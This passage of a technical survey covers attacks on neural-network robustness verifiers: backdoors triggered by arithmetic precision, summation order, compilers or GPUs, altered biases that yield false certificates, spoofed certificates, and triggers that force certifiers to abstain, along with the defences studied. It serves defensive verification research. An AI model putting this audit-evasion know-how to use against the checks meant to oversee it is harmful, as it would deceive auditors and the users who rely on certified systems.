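Both intervals contain the exact answer. But suppose the verifier adds in the second order and the deployed network adds in the first. The verifier's interval is then a single number, the exact answer, and the network outputs a different number. Tightening the bounds doesn't help, because the interval already has zero width.

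A difference in precision has the same effect. A verifier that works in 64 bits need not widen its interval around a sum it computes exactly, even if a 32-bit network rounds that sum.

### Building a detector

Szász and colleagues built four adversarial networks. Precision distinguishes 32-bit from 64-bit arithmetic, and Order1, Order2 and Order3 respond to the order of summation. Each network contains a detector that controls whether a backdoor is active.

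The sum $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ is enough to detect precision, provided that the machine adds from left to right. Splitting it over two layers removes that condition, because a sum of two terms has only one order:

$$P = \max(2^{24} + 1,\ 0), \qquad Q = \max(P - 2^{24},\ 0).$$

In 64-bit arithmetic, $P$ is $2^{24} + 1$ and $Q$ is 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic, $P$ rounds to $2^{24}$ and $Q$ is 0. Neither $P$ nor $Q$ depends on the image the network is classifying.

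An order detector needs a sum with at least three terms. Adding $-2^{53}$ to the numbers in Szász's example gives one that can be worked by hand. In 64-bit arithmetic, the four terms $2^{53}$, $1$, $1$ and $-2^{53}$ produce three different totals:

| Order of addition | Total |
|---|---|
| Left to right: $((2^{53} + 1) + 1) - 2^{53}$ | 0 |
| In pairs: $(2^{53} + 1) + (1 - 2^{53})$ | 1 |
| Large terms first: $(2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 + 1$ | 2 |

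In the first row, both ones are lost to rounding. In the second, the first 1 is lost, but the other is kept because the machine can store $1 - 2^{53}$ exactly. In the third, the large terms cancel before they can cause any rounding error. Programs running on a single processor core often add from left to right, while parallel hardware tends to add in groups, so the total is evidence of where the network is running.

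The detector's total, $D$, can then control a backdoor like the one in the 2021 digit classifier, which holds an original and a shifted copy of the ten scores and suppresses one of them. The network subtracts $2000D$ from the shifted copy and $2000\max(1 - D,\ 0)$ from the original. If $D$ is 1 or 2, this suppresses the shifted copy and the classifier works normally. If $D$ is 0, it suppresses the original and every digit gets the wrong label.

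Searching the region around an image could expose the 2021 backdoor, but it would find nothing here, because $D$ has the same harmless value for every input on the auditor's machine. PGD, random sampling and ordinary accuracy tests therefore all give the same results there as they would for a clean classifier. Running a single test image on the machine where $D$ is 0 would probably reveal the problem.

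Szász and colleagues report that every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these deployment-specific attacks. They concede that the large weights in their detectors are easy to spot, but an attacker could spread the weights over a chain of layers, as was done in 2021.

Adding noise to the weights, the defence proposed in 2021, should also work against detectors of this kind, but the noise has to suit the size of the weights. With relative noise $\eta$, the two copies of $2^{24}$ in the precision detector no longer cancel but differ by up to $2^{25}\eta$. For $\eta = 10^{-9}$, the level that worked best against the 2021 switch, the difference is at most about 0.03, which is too small to matter. For $\eta = 10^{-3}$, it can exceed 30,000. The detector then outputs either 0 in both precisions or a large number in both, so the backdoor is either permanently on, which any accuracy test would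 show, or permanently off.

Szász and colleagues count Order3 as an attack even though none of the environments they tested showed the behaviour it detects. Their definition of practical soundness allows for stochastic environments, where the order of operations can change from one run to the next, so a verdict has to hold for every order the environment permits and not only for those someone has seen. Order3 is as good as the other attacks as evidence that a verifier falls short of this definition, but it is weaker evidence of danger to a customer unless the submitter also supplies the runtime and can choose the order.

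### Compilers and graphics cards as triggers

Two later attacks suggest that a submitter could realistically know the deployment environment in advance, since they need only ordinary software and hardware that the submitter hasn't modified. Neither was aimed at verifiers, but both produce networks that pass inspection in one environment and misbehave in another.

The first uses the compiler, a program that turns a trained network into fast code for particular hardware. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a simple case of what compilers do. A network that computes

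$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}}$$

becomes one that computes $0.1x + 0.2$. The two formulas are equal on paper, but they round differently. Across three compilers and two kinds of hardware, Chen and colleagues measured differences between original and compiled networks of roughly $10^{-6}$ or less, and none of these changed a label on the 100 test inputs they tried for each network.

The attack amplifies these differences by splitting the network in two at an activation layer and tuning it so that the tiny discrepancy at that layer becomes a large change in the second half's input. The backdoor needs a trigger pattern in the input, but the pattern has no effect before compilation. Four backdoor detectors found nothing suspicious in the uncompiled networks. After compilation with an unmodified compiler, the trigger worked every time on all six networks tested. On inputs without the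 trigger, the compiled and uncompiled versions always agreed.

An auditor who verifies the uncompiled file is therefore examining a network with no working backdoor, and the verdict may be correct for that file but wrong for the compiled program. Verifying the compiled program would solve this in principle, but the verifiers described so far start from a network's layers and weights, and Chen and colleagues note that compiled networks often lack the high-level information in the original.

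The second attack exploits differences between graphics cards. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) multiplied a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01 by its transpose and summed the diagonal, which should give exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905, because the two cards group the additions differently. The researchers assume that the victim develops a product on one type of card and runs the finished version on another. The attacker supplies the network, perhaps through a public repository, and wants it to mislabel one chosen image, but only on the production card. If the victim later investigates the image on a development machine, the network classifies it correctly.

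The attack alternates between two steps:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the two highest scores for the chosen image are nearly tied. Penalties keep the original label in front and the weights close to their old values.
2. The attacker makes 256 variants of the network and runs them on both cards, looking for one that gives different labels. Half of the variants have their weights rearranged in a way that changes the order of addition but not the exact function. The other half have five flipped bits somewhere in the weights.

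Möller and colleagues tried the attack on every pairing of five Nvidia platforms with three image classifiers. Six rounds were enough for it to succeed at least about 94% of the time, except with one classifier on two versions of the A100, which performed identical arithmetic and so left no difference to exploit. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

This attack affects fewer inputs than the detectors of Szász and colleagues, which can change the label of every input. It mostly fails with five chosen images instead of one. Its advantage is that it needs no suspiciously large weights.

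Möller and colleagues didn't run a verifier on these networks. A local robustness check on the chosen image should fail at any ordinary radius, since the top two scores are almost equal and a slight change to the image would reverse their order. The attacker therefore has to rely on the auditor not checking that image, which is a safe assumption if the attacker picks the image and keeps the choice secret.

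Of the defences tested, a brief round of further training was the most effective. After a single training step on clean data, the backdoor still worked in 5.98% of cases for one classifier, 0.34% for another and none for the third. Running the network at mixed precision was less reliable and left 10% to 25% of the backdoors working. Changing the number of images processed together stopped some backdoors but not others. Further training changes the network, so an auditor who uses it has to verify the new version again.

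### Which runtime a verdict covers

A verifier's developer might reasonably object that no tool can cover every runtime. The customer may change the graphics card, software library or compiler after the check, and there are a huge number of possible orders of addition. Even if a + b and b + a count as the same, there are 15 ways to add four numbers and more than 34 million ways to add ten. A single neuron in a digit classifier can have several hundred inputs to add.

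According to Szász's slides, a network has to be verified together with the environment it is deployed in. This makes the task smaller, because the verifier no longer has to cover every conceivable machine. But it also means that a verdict is incomplete if it doesn't name an environment, and most robustness certificates don't. The annual verification competition avoids this problem for its own purposes by fixing a reference runtime.

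As a remedy, Szász and colleagues sketch a deterministic runtime. For each neuron, the deployer fixes an expression tree that specifies which numbers the machine adds together, in what order and at what precision. The verifier follows the same tree and rounds outward at each step, so its intervals contain whatever the deployed network computes. Given the order detector above, such a verifier would find the backdoor active if the tree adds from left to right, and would otherwise correctly prove it inactive.

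Fixing the order of a deployed network's arithmetic limits the freedom to rearrange operations, which is where much of the speed of modern hardware comes from. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural network computations across different machines, describes libraries of reproducible operations as carrying a "non-trivial performance and engineering cost". It also mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order of addition from the behaviour of a given combination of software and hardware. An auditor could use such a tool to check whether a runtime follows the order its supplier declared, as long as the order doesn't vary between runs.

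The verifier is also more constrained, because the better forms of bound propagation cancel terms algebraically, as in the two-neuron example, and the machine does not. To keep using the method, a verifier has to add an allowance for the rounding that the algebra ignores, and these allowances accumulate through the layers. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

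### An error bound that holds in any order

There is a way to cover many orders at once without enumerating them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a classical result of numerical analysis. For a sum of $n$ products $w_i z_i$, ignoring a tiny term for numbers close to zero,

$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \le \gamma_n \sum_i |w_i z_i|, \qquad \gamma_n = (1 + u)^n - 1,$$

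where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding, $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $2^{-53}$ in 64-bit. The bound is the same whatever the order of addition.

For the four-term order detector, the sum of absolute values is about $2^{54}$ and $\gamma_4$ is about $2^{-51}$, so the allowance is about 8. The exact total is 2, so the computed total lies between $-6$ and 10. All three totals in the table are in that range. A verifier using this bound could not establish that the backdoor is off and would have to return "unknown".

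Murray applies the idea to a fast kind of certifier that computes a Lipschitz constant $L$ instead of analysing individual neurons. $L$ limits how much the margin between two classes can change per unit of distance in the input. Distance here is Euclidean, not the largest change to any one pixel. If the margin at an image exceeds $L\varepsilon$, no change of size $\varepsilon$ can alter the label. $L$ is usually a considerable overestimate, so one might hope the slack would absorb any rounding.

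To test this, Murray attacked a certifier that he and two colleagues had published in 2025. It computes in exact fractions, and a machine-checked proof shows that it is sound for networks in exact arithmetic. On ordinarily trained networks, he searched the certified test images at the standard radii and found no false certificate. He then acted as a hostile submitter and changed only the biases. For the MNIST classifier, he added one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and gave the output layer a bias that subtracts the added contribution. In exact arithmetic this changes very little, and $L$ doesn't depend on the biases at all. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below one million are about 0.06 apart, so the small signals that distinguish digits lose much of their detail before the subtraction.

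The rigged classifier still labelled 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network labels differently. Similar changes to classifiers for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, produced 204 and 370 false certificates. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples. Exact fractions therefore failed as Zombori and colleagues had predicted, even in a formally verified certifier.

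Murray's repair subtracts two more terms before it compares the margin with zero:

$$\text{margin} - L\varepsilon - (E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0.$$

The first bounds the rounding error at the image, and the second bounds it at every point within $\varepsilon$. The certifier also checks that no number in the computation can exceed the format's largest value. It certifies nothing on the rigged networks at the standard radii, which removes all the false certificates along with any true ones.

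For networks that weren't built to fool a verifier, the drop in the percentage of test images certified depends on the task. The table gives these percentages. In the last column, the certifier also runs the network once in 64-bit arithmetic to replace some worst-case estimates with measurements.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
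| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

Each image takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. For comparison, Murray ran GPUPoly, an existing bound-propagation verifier that accounts for floating-point rounding. In 32-bit mode, GPUPoly verified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers he tried.

This answers part of the objection about runtimes. A certificate of this kind remains valid if the order of addition changes, though the machine-checked proof covers only addition in sequence, and the extension to other orders relies on the textbook result. The auditor still has to know the number format, and at 16 bits the certifier cannot certify any networks, even honest ones. The certifier is an unverified Python program that handles only plain networks of fully connected ReLU layers. The theory also assumes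 that the machine rounds each operation separately in the standard way. Murray leaves open the case of fused operations and hardware-specific routines, which compilers and graphics cards use for speed.

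## Inputs chosen to break or misuse a certificate

Murray had to alter a network's biases before he could find false certificates at the radii people normally use. An attacker who can't alter the network can still submit images chosen to get a false certificate from a complete verifier, or a true certificate for a wrong label. An attacker who has planted a trigger in the network can also stop a certifier from issuing certificates at all.

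### An image pair that contradicts the verifier

Jia and Rinard looked for pairs of images within $\epsilon$ of each other where MIPVerify certifies the first image but the network, run in PyTorch, gives the second a different label. They trained two small convolutional networks to resist changes of up to $\epsilon$, one for MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and one for CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 2/255$, and did not alter the weights afterwards.

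The attack uses the noise that rounding adds to a network's output. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by at most $10^{-6}$, the scores varied erratically even though no ReLU switched on or off. Variations this small can change a label only if the two highest scores are almost tied, so the attacker needs a certified ball that contains an input where they nearly tie.

Such a ball exists for almost any network. Take the smallest margin anywhere in the ball around an image $x_0$. This number changes continuously as $x_0$ moves. It is positive at an image that the network classifies robustly and negative at an image with another label, so somewhere in between it is positive but as small as the attacker likes. The search for that place has three steps:

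1. The attacker darkens a test image by multiplying every pixel by a factor $\alpha$. A binary search finds a value of $\alpha$ at which MIPVerify certifies the image, although it no longer does so if $\alpha$ drops by another $10^{-7}$. The image still looks natural.
2. The attacker looks for the weakest point in the ball around the darkened image by subtracting a tolerance $\tau$ from the margin and running MIPVerify again. If the property still holds, $\tau$ goes up, and if MIPVerify returns a counterexample, $\tau$ goes down. Once the two cases are less than $10^{-7}$ apart, the last counterexample is an image with almost the smallest margin in the ball.
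3. The attacker adds random changes of up to $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to small patches of that image, keeps those that lower the margin in the PyTorch implementation under attack, and never leaves the ball. The search stops after 1,000 rounds.

The first two steps rely mostly on MIPVerify. The third step has to be repeated for each implementation, because each one rounds differently. Jia and Rinard tried 32 certified test images from each of the two datasets on five implementations of convolution, and the attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

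| Implementation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm computes convolutions faster, and its output fluctuated about a hundred times as much as the others'.

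Many of the failures occurred because the verifier was slow. Near the boundary, the solver often exceeded its six-minute limit, so the second step produced a usable image for only 18 MNIST images and 26 CIFAR-10 images. The third step succeeded against Winograd for 25 of those 26. A faster verifier would therefore make this attack more effective.

In the first version of their paper, Jia and Rinard also lowered the final bias of the correct class by the largest tolerance that MIPVerify had certified. This brings the network closer to a tie but should leave the certificate in place. The change raised the number of successes from 82 to 115, and the altered networks kept an accuracy of at least 97.83% on MNIST and 58.74% on CIFAR-10. A submitter could do the same by changing one number in the file.

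When Jia and Rinard left the network unchanged, the certificates they refuted were for images they had darkened. The misclassified image can lie far outside the ball around the original test image. The attack therefore matters most to someone who certifies whatever images they receive, and much less to an auditor who chooses the images in advance.

### A network built for CROWN

The darkened images did not fool CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to certify a near tie. To fool CROWN, Jia and Rinard designed the network as well.

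Their network takes a 13 × 13 image and passes it through a convolution and two layers of 16 neurons, all with random weights. It ends in a single neuron $u$ and gives the two classes the scores $u$ and $10^{-7}$. Jia and Rinard chose the biases so that, throughout the ball, every earlier ReLU is on and $u$ is off, with the input to $u$ reaching exactly 0 at one corner. In exact arithmetic, the scores are therefore 0 and $10^{-7}$ everywhere in the ball, so the network always picks the second class.

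CROWN proves this with a shortcut that verifiers typically need for speed. If all the ReLUs in a layer are always on, the layer is linear, so the verifier can merge it with the next one by multiplying their weights in advance. The deployed network still computes one layer at a time and rounds after each operation. At the critical corner, the rounding errors can raise $u$ above $10^{-7}$, which makes the network output the first class. The attacker can calculate the corner's location from the merged weights. A random search starting there found misclassified inputs for all five implementations.

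A winning margin of $10^{-7}$ would look odd to an auditor. Jia and Rinard suggest making the scores look normal by multiplying them by $10^7$ and limiting them to the range from $-2$ to 2. The attacker can hide the factor of $10^7$ by spreading it over several layers, as with the large weights of the roundoff backdoor.

### Certified radii that round up

Some certifiers return a radius within which the label cannot change, instead of a verdict for a fixed $\epsilon$. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked such radii in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. Their attack uses ordinary test images, which makes it stronger than one that needs specially darkened images.

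The simplest case is a linear classifier, which assigns one of two labels according to the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. The Euclidean distance from $x$ to the boundary is

$$R = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

No image closer than $R$ to the original has the other label, but some images just beyond $R$ do. The computer rounds $R$, and if it rounds up, some images between $R$ and the computed radius have the other label.

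The shell can be as thin as $10^{-13}$, so PGD steps over it. Jin and colleagues instead go from the image straight towards the boundary, stop at the computed radius, and try thousands of neighbouring points, moving each coordinate by at most two representable numbers. For one handwritten 1, with pixels from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925, but they found an image at distance 333.6087764918924 that the classifier labels 0.

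That distance is also rounded, so Jin and colleagues count successes in two ways. Under the lenient count, an attack succeeds if the distance computed by ordinary software is within the radius. Under the strict count, a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance must be within the radius. On random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time by the lenient count, roughly as often as a radius rounds up, and about 5% of the time by the strict count. On 45 linear classifiers trained to tell pairs of digits apart, the highest rates were 23.24% by the lenient count and 0.16% by the strict count. Most of the lenient successes therefore also depend on an error in measuring the distance.

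For neural networks, Jin and colleagues used only the lenient count. The verifiers they attacked don't return a radius, so they first found a misclassified image and then checked whether the verifier would certify a ball that reaches exactly to that image.

- β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 such balls, or 2.6%, on a network with a single hidden neuron.
- A MILP verifier that uses Gurobi wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671, or 15.83%, on a normally trained network with 100 hidden neurons.

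These rates apply only to balls whose edge touches a known counterexample. If the radius were fixed in advance, few images would have a counterexample that close to the edge.

Jin and colleagues report a rate of up to 21.11% for randomised smoothing, but rounding probably accounts for only part of it. That rate is for a certifier that classified 100 noisy copies of each image, and it fell to 4.79% with 10,000 copies. The drop suggests sampling error, because extra copies don't make the arithmetic more precise.

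### Allowing for the rounding

Jia and Rinard reject the precaution of claiming slightly less than the verifier proved, such as verifying at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and promising 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the error is smaller than the allowance. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier that they could attack even after subtracting 0.1 from the radius. In an extreme example, with inputs in the billions and weights of a few billionths, the error in the radius reached about 1,000. The size of a safe allowance depends on the weights, which a hostile submitter controls.

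Jin and colleagues propose computing the radius with interval arithmetic that rounds outward, then reporting the lower end of the interval. When they did this for the random linear classifiers, their attack never succeeded by either count. The fix doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network.

Jia and Rinard suggest making the network and the verifier agree by restricting the numbers a network may use. If every activation is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight is a multiple of $s_1$, each exact sum of their products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If no implementation is wrong by more than $E$, and $s_0 s_1 > 2E$, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of $s_0 s_1$ gives the exact answer, whatever the order of addition. The drawback, they wrote in 2021, was that researchers had done little work on training such networks to be robust.

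Later work has found more errors of this kind and measured how much they matter. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a fault in an earlier certifier based on Lipschitz constants. The example network turns a number $x$ into two scores, $tx$ and $-tx$, where $t$ is tiny. The label changes at $x = 0$, but the earlier certifier calculates a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it would accept any radius around any input other than 0. The paper's new certifier avoids this fault and gives a bound of about $7 \times 10^{-12}$. This is the certifier that Murray later defeated with altered biases, even though it uses exact fractions.

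Murray also attacked this certifier by choosing inputs, without altering his three image classifiers. He moved from a test image across the decision boundary, then repeatedly halved the distance to get as close to the boundary as possible. He stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each network. In 32-bit arithmetic, their radii were between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, whereas the standard radii for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3. When he ran the networks in 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between $4 \times 10^{-4}$ and $9 \times 10^{-3}$.

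So an attacker who can only choose inputs gains very little against a conservative certifier and an honestly trained network, at least in 32-bit arithmetic. A complete verifier leaves no safety margin, because it tries to certify everything up to the boundary. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum among the current verifiers that assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations.

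One alternative is to translate the network into a C program and give it to a general program verifier that models floating-point arithmetic, but these tools can't yet replace a specialised verifier. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks. With its default settings, CBMC answered the most tasks correctly, 371, but it also reported 121 violations that don't exist. ESBMC made no mistakes with its default settings, but it solved only 162 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest. PeSCo wrongly reported that the property held in 10 cases, which is the error that matters most to someone relying on the verdict.

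An auditor can make the attacks in this section much harder by choosing the images and the radius without the submitter's help. This removes the submitter's control over how close an image is to the boundary, unless the submitter can adjust the weights to suit the images.

### True certificates for wrong labels

More careful arithmetic does not prevent attacks in which the certificate is true. Someone who receives a certified label may assume that nobody has tampered with the image. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images so that certified classifiers mislabelled them and still issued certificates, often with a larger radius than for the original image. They call such certificates "spoofed".

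An ordinary adversarial example differs from the original by a small amount in every pixel, which keeps the change invisible but tends to leave the image near a decision boundary, where certificates are weak. Ghiasi and colleagues allow large changes and rely on a different way to hide them. Their method, the Shadow Attack, looks for a change $\delta$ and a wrong label $\bar y$ that minimise

$$L(x + \delta,\ \bar y) + \lambda_c\, C(\delta) + \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) + \lambda_s\, D(\delta).$$

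The first term, $L$, is small when the classifier gives the altered image the wrong label with a strong certificate. The other three keep the change inconspicuous, and the constants $\lambda$ set their relative weights. $C$ limits the average change in each colour channel. $TV$, the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the change smooth. $D$ penalises differences between the red, green and blue changes, so that parts of the picture become lighter or darker without changing hue. The result looks like a soft shadow over the image.

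The form of $L$ depends on the certifier. In randomised smoothing, the certified radius is large if nearly all the noisy copies of an image receive the same label. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore took 400 noisy copies of the altered image and minimised their average loss for the wrong label. The attack found a certified wrong label for every image on which the smoothed classifier gave an answer. A stricter version that makes the same change to all three colour channels succeeded 98.5% of the time.

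The table compares the average certified radii. The noise level is the standard deviation of the noise in the copies, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Noise level | Clean images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
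| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images got the larger radius at every noise level. On ImageNet, they got a larger radius only at the lowest noise level, and the difference was slight. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image to save time, so a full search might have found larger radii.

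They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a method that trains networks so that bound propagation can certify them against small changes to every pixel. Here $L$ is the method's bound-based training loss, computed with the wrong label. At a radius of 8/255, nine small networks gave a certified wrong label to 33% of the attack images on average, and a certified correct label to only 28% of the clean ones. At 2/255, the paper's text reports a success rate of roughly 15% for the attack, but its results table implies 46% for the small networks and 50% for the large ones.

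None of this violates soundness. In one example, a smoothed classifier labels an altered photograph of a black swan as a hook. Its certificate means that the classifier also labels every image within a certain distance of the altered photograph as a hook, which is true. The original photograph is beyond that distance, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The property that the certifier proved doesn't involve the correct label, swan.

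An auditor with a labelled test set would count the hook as an error, whether or not it had a certificate. The attack succeeds in deployment, where nobody has the correct label to compare. Refusing answers with a small radius wouldn't help, because on CIFAR-10 the altered images tend to have larger radii than the clean ones. A more robust classifier may not solve the problem either. When Ghiasi and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier trained on adversarial examples, the clean images had an average radius of 0.60 and the attack images had an average of 0.65.

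A defender can treat the certificate as evidence that the label is stable and get evidence that the label is correct from another source, such as a second sensor. Certifying a larger ball would catch the Shadow Attack only if the ball reached the original image, and the attack has no fixed limit on the distance between the original and altered images.

The radius can also help an attacker. If a classifier certifies its label within a radius of 0.3, an attacker knows that no smaller change will work and can skip searching within that distance. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents an attack that uses certificates in a similar way. The attack found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. A defender can hide the radius from people who submit inputs, but this won't stop anyone who has a copy of the network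 and can compute the radius.

### Triggers that make a certifier abstain

A system that certifies each input as it arrives typically abstains on inputs it can't certify and passes them to a fallback, such as a person, a slower program or a simpler model. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, planted a trigger that makes the certifier abstain on almost any image, so the fallback has to handle nearly everything. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because a sound verifier may return "unknown" for any input.

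Their trigger is a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the top-left corner. In the direct version of the attack, the attacker trains the network and sells or gives it to the victim. The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. One rewards correct labels on ordinary images and another rewards certified robustness on them, so the network passes the victim's tests. The third applies to images with the trigger:

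$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = \max\left(0,\ \min_{i \neq y} \left(\underline{o}_y - \overline{o}_i\right)\right).$$

Here $\underline{o}_y$ is the certifier's lower bound on the score of the correct label $y$, and $\overline{o}_i$ is its upper bound on the score of another label $i$. The certifier can certify $y$ only if the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds. Training reduces the smallest gap between the lower bound and any upper bound to zero, at which point the proof fails.

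In the indirect version, the victim trains the network, and the attacker only adds images equal to 1% of the original set to the training data. These images carry the trigger and random labels. The network can't learn a consistent label for them, so its class scores for triggered images stay close together and the certifier's bounds overlap.

The abstention rates below come from the shares of test images that Lorenz and colleagues could certify. "Adversarial" training uses examples found by PGD, and "provable" training uses CROWN-IBP. The radius is 0.02 for MNIST and 0.005 for the traffic signs.

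| Data and attack | Victim's training | Abstains without trigger | Abstains with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, direct | none (attacker trains) | 2.9% | 85.4% |
| MNIST, indirect | ordinary | 13.4% | 84.4% |
| MNIST, indirect | adversarial | 8.5% | 84.3% |
| MNIST, indirect | provable | 2.8% | 66.2% |
| Traffic signs, indirect | ordinary | 61.6% | 86.9% |
| Traffic signs, indirect | adversarial | 43.6% | 82.5% |
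| Traffic signs, indirect | provable | 17.8% | 59.2% |

The direct attack also lowers accuracy on triggered images, which might reveal the attack if the victim tested one. Lorenz and colleagues added a fourth loss to prevent this drop. The network then labelled 98.6% of the triggered MNIST digits correctly, but the certifier still abstained on 92.2% of them at a radius of 0.03 and on all of them at 0.05.

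With provable training, the indirect attack caused few abstentions at large radii, but the certifier mostly certified wrong labels, as in the Shadow Attack. At a radius of 0.05, it abstained on only 6.4% of the triggered digits. Across the networks trained this way, the average accuracy on triggered digits was 8.8%, no better than guessing. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that this kind of training emphasizes a wide margin so much that the network learns to give some label robustly even if the labels it saw were random.

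The evidence is weaker for larger networks. On a traffic-sign network with six convolutional layers, the certifier could certify only 20% of ordinary images at a radius of 0.005, and the trigger reduced this to 10%. A system using such a network would depend on its fallback for most images even without an attack.

If the system abstains on a fraction $a$ of its inputs, the average cost per input is

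$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\, c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network to classify an image. At the direct attack's abstention rates on MNIST, the average time per image rises from 30 to 855 times that of a single network prediction if every input carries the trigger. One of their examples is a sticker on a traffic sign that forces every passing self-driving car to hand control to its driver. In another, an app store sends any app it can't certify as harmless to a human reviewer, and an attacker who puts the trigger into a popular software library could flood the reviewers with harmless apps.

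Three defences against backdoors did little. Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that sends every image to the same label, and it found none because this trigger doesn't push images towards any one label. A second detector, which compares how strongly the scores react, failed for the same reason. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data. After it had removed 75% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, the certifier could certify 90.8% of the ordinary images but only 38.0% of the triggered ones, up from 15.6%.

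A slower, more precise verifier might certify some of the remaining images, because the direct attack trains against the certifier's bounds and can make the proof fail on an image that has no counterexample nearby. But Lorenz and colleagues count such a verifier as another slow fallback, which an attacker can overload like any other.

Certifying only before deployment would avoid the overload, but those certificates cover only the test images, not the triggered ones that arrive later. Lorenz and colleagues therefore advise operators to build a fallback that can handle the system's full load, since the abstention rate on clean data does not predict the rate an attacker can cause. They also want certifiers with a proven limit on how often anyone can force them to abstain.

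## Testing verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples

Researchers discovered the false certificates in the previous sections because they had counterexamples that contradicted them. Users ordinarily have no such counterexample, so when a verifier returns "verified" and no other tool finds one, the result may be correct, or the verifier may have a bug and the counterexample may be hard to find.

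This problem arose at VNN-COMP 2023. The developers of α,β-CROWN had contributed a benchmark of Vision Transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. No tool found a counterexample to any of the benchmark's claims, and one entrant, Marabou, reported all of them as verified. Zhou and colleagues recount that these verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

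Marabou's score might have raised suspicion, but a real breakthrough could have produced the same score. The benchmark was also unlikely to expose the error. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's creators had removed the test images for which PGD found an adversarial example, along with those that simple bound propagation could already verify. This made the benchmark harder, but also removed most of the images on which a "verified" result could have been proved wrong. In 2025, α,β-CROWN verified 125 of the benchmark's 200 claims, more than any other tool.

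A tool can get a perfect score without proving that any property holds. SobolBox, another 2025 entrant, samples inputs and refines the most extreme ones, and its developer describes its "unsat" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, it gave 59 "verified" verdicts and one "falsified", the same tally as α,β-CROWN and four other tools.

### Hiding a counterexample by training

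To give such tests a known answer, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with counterexamples at points they had chosen in advance. They first posted the resulting benchmark, SoundnessBench, in December 2024. It contains 26 small networks, which they built as follows:

1. They drew 20 random inputs for each network, with every coordinate between −1 and 1, and gave each input a random label, 0 or 1. The inputs have 10, 25 or 75 coordinates, and ε is 0.2 or 0.5. The balls around the inputs don't overlap.
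2. For ten of the inputs, they planted a point in the ball by moving every coordinate up or down by between 0.98ε and ε. At ε = 0.2, each coordinate moves by between 0.196 and 0.2, so the planted point lies close to a corner of the ball. A ball in 25 dimensions has about 34 million corners.
3. They trained the network to mislabel the planted points and to label everything else in the 20 balls correctly.
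4. They discarded every planted counterexample whose ball failed a much stronger search.

The third step combines two losses. For each planted point, the first loss is

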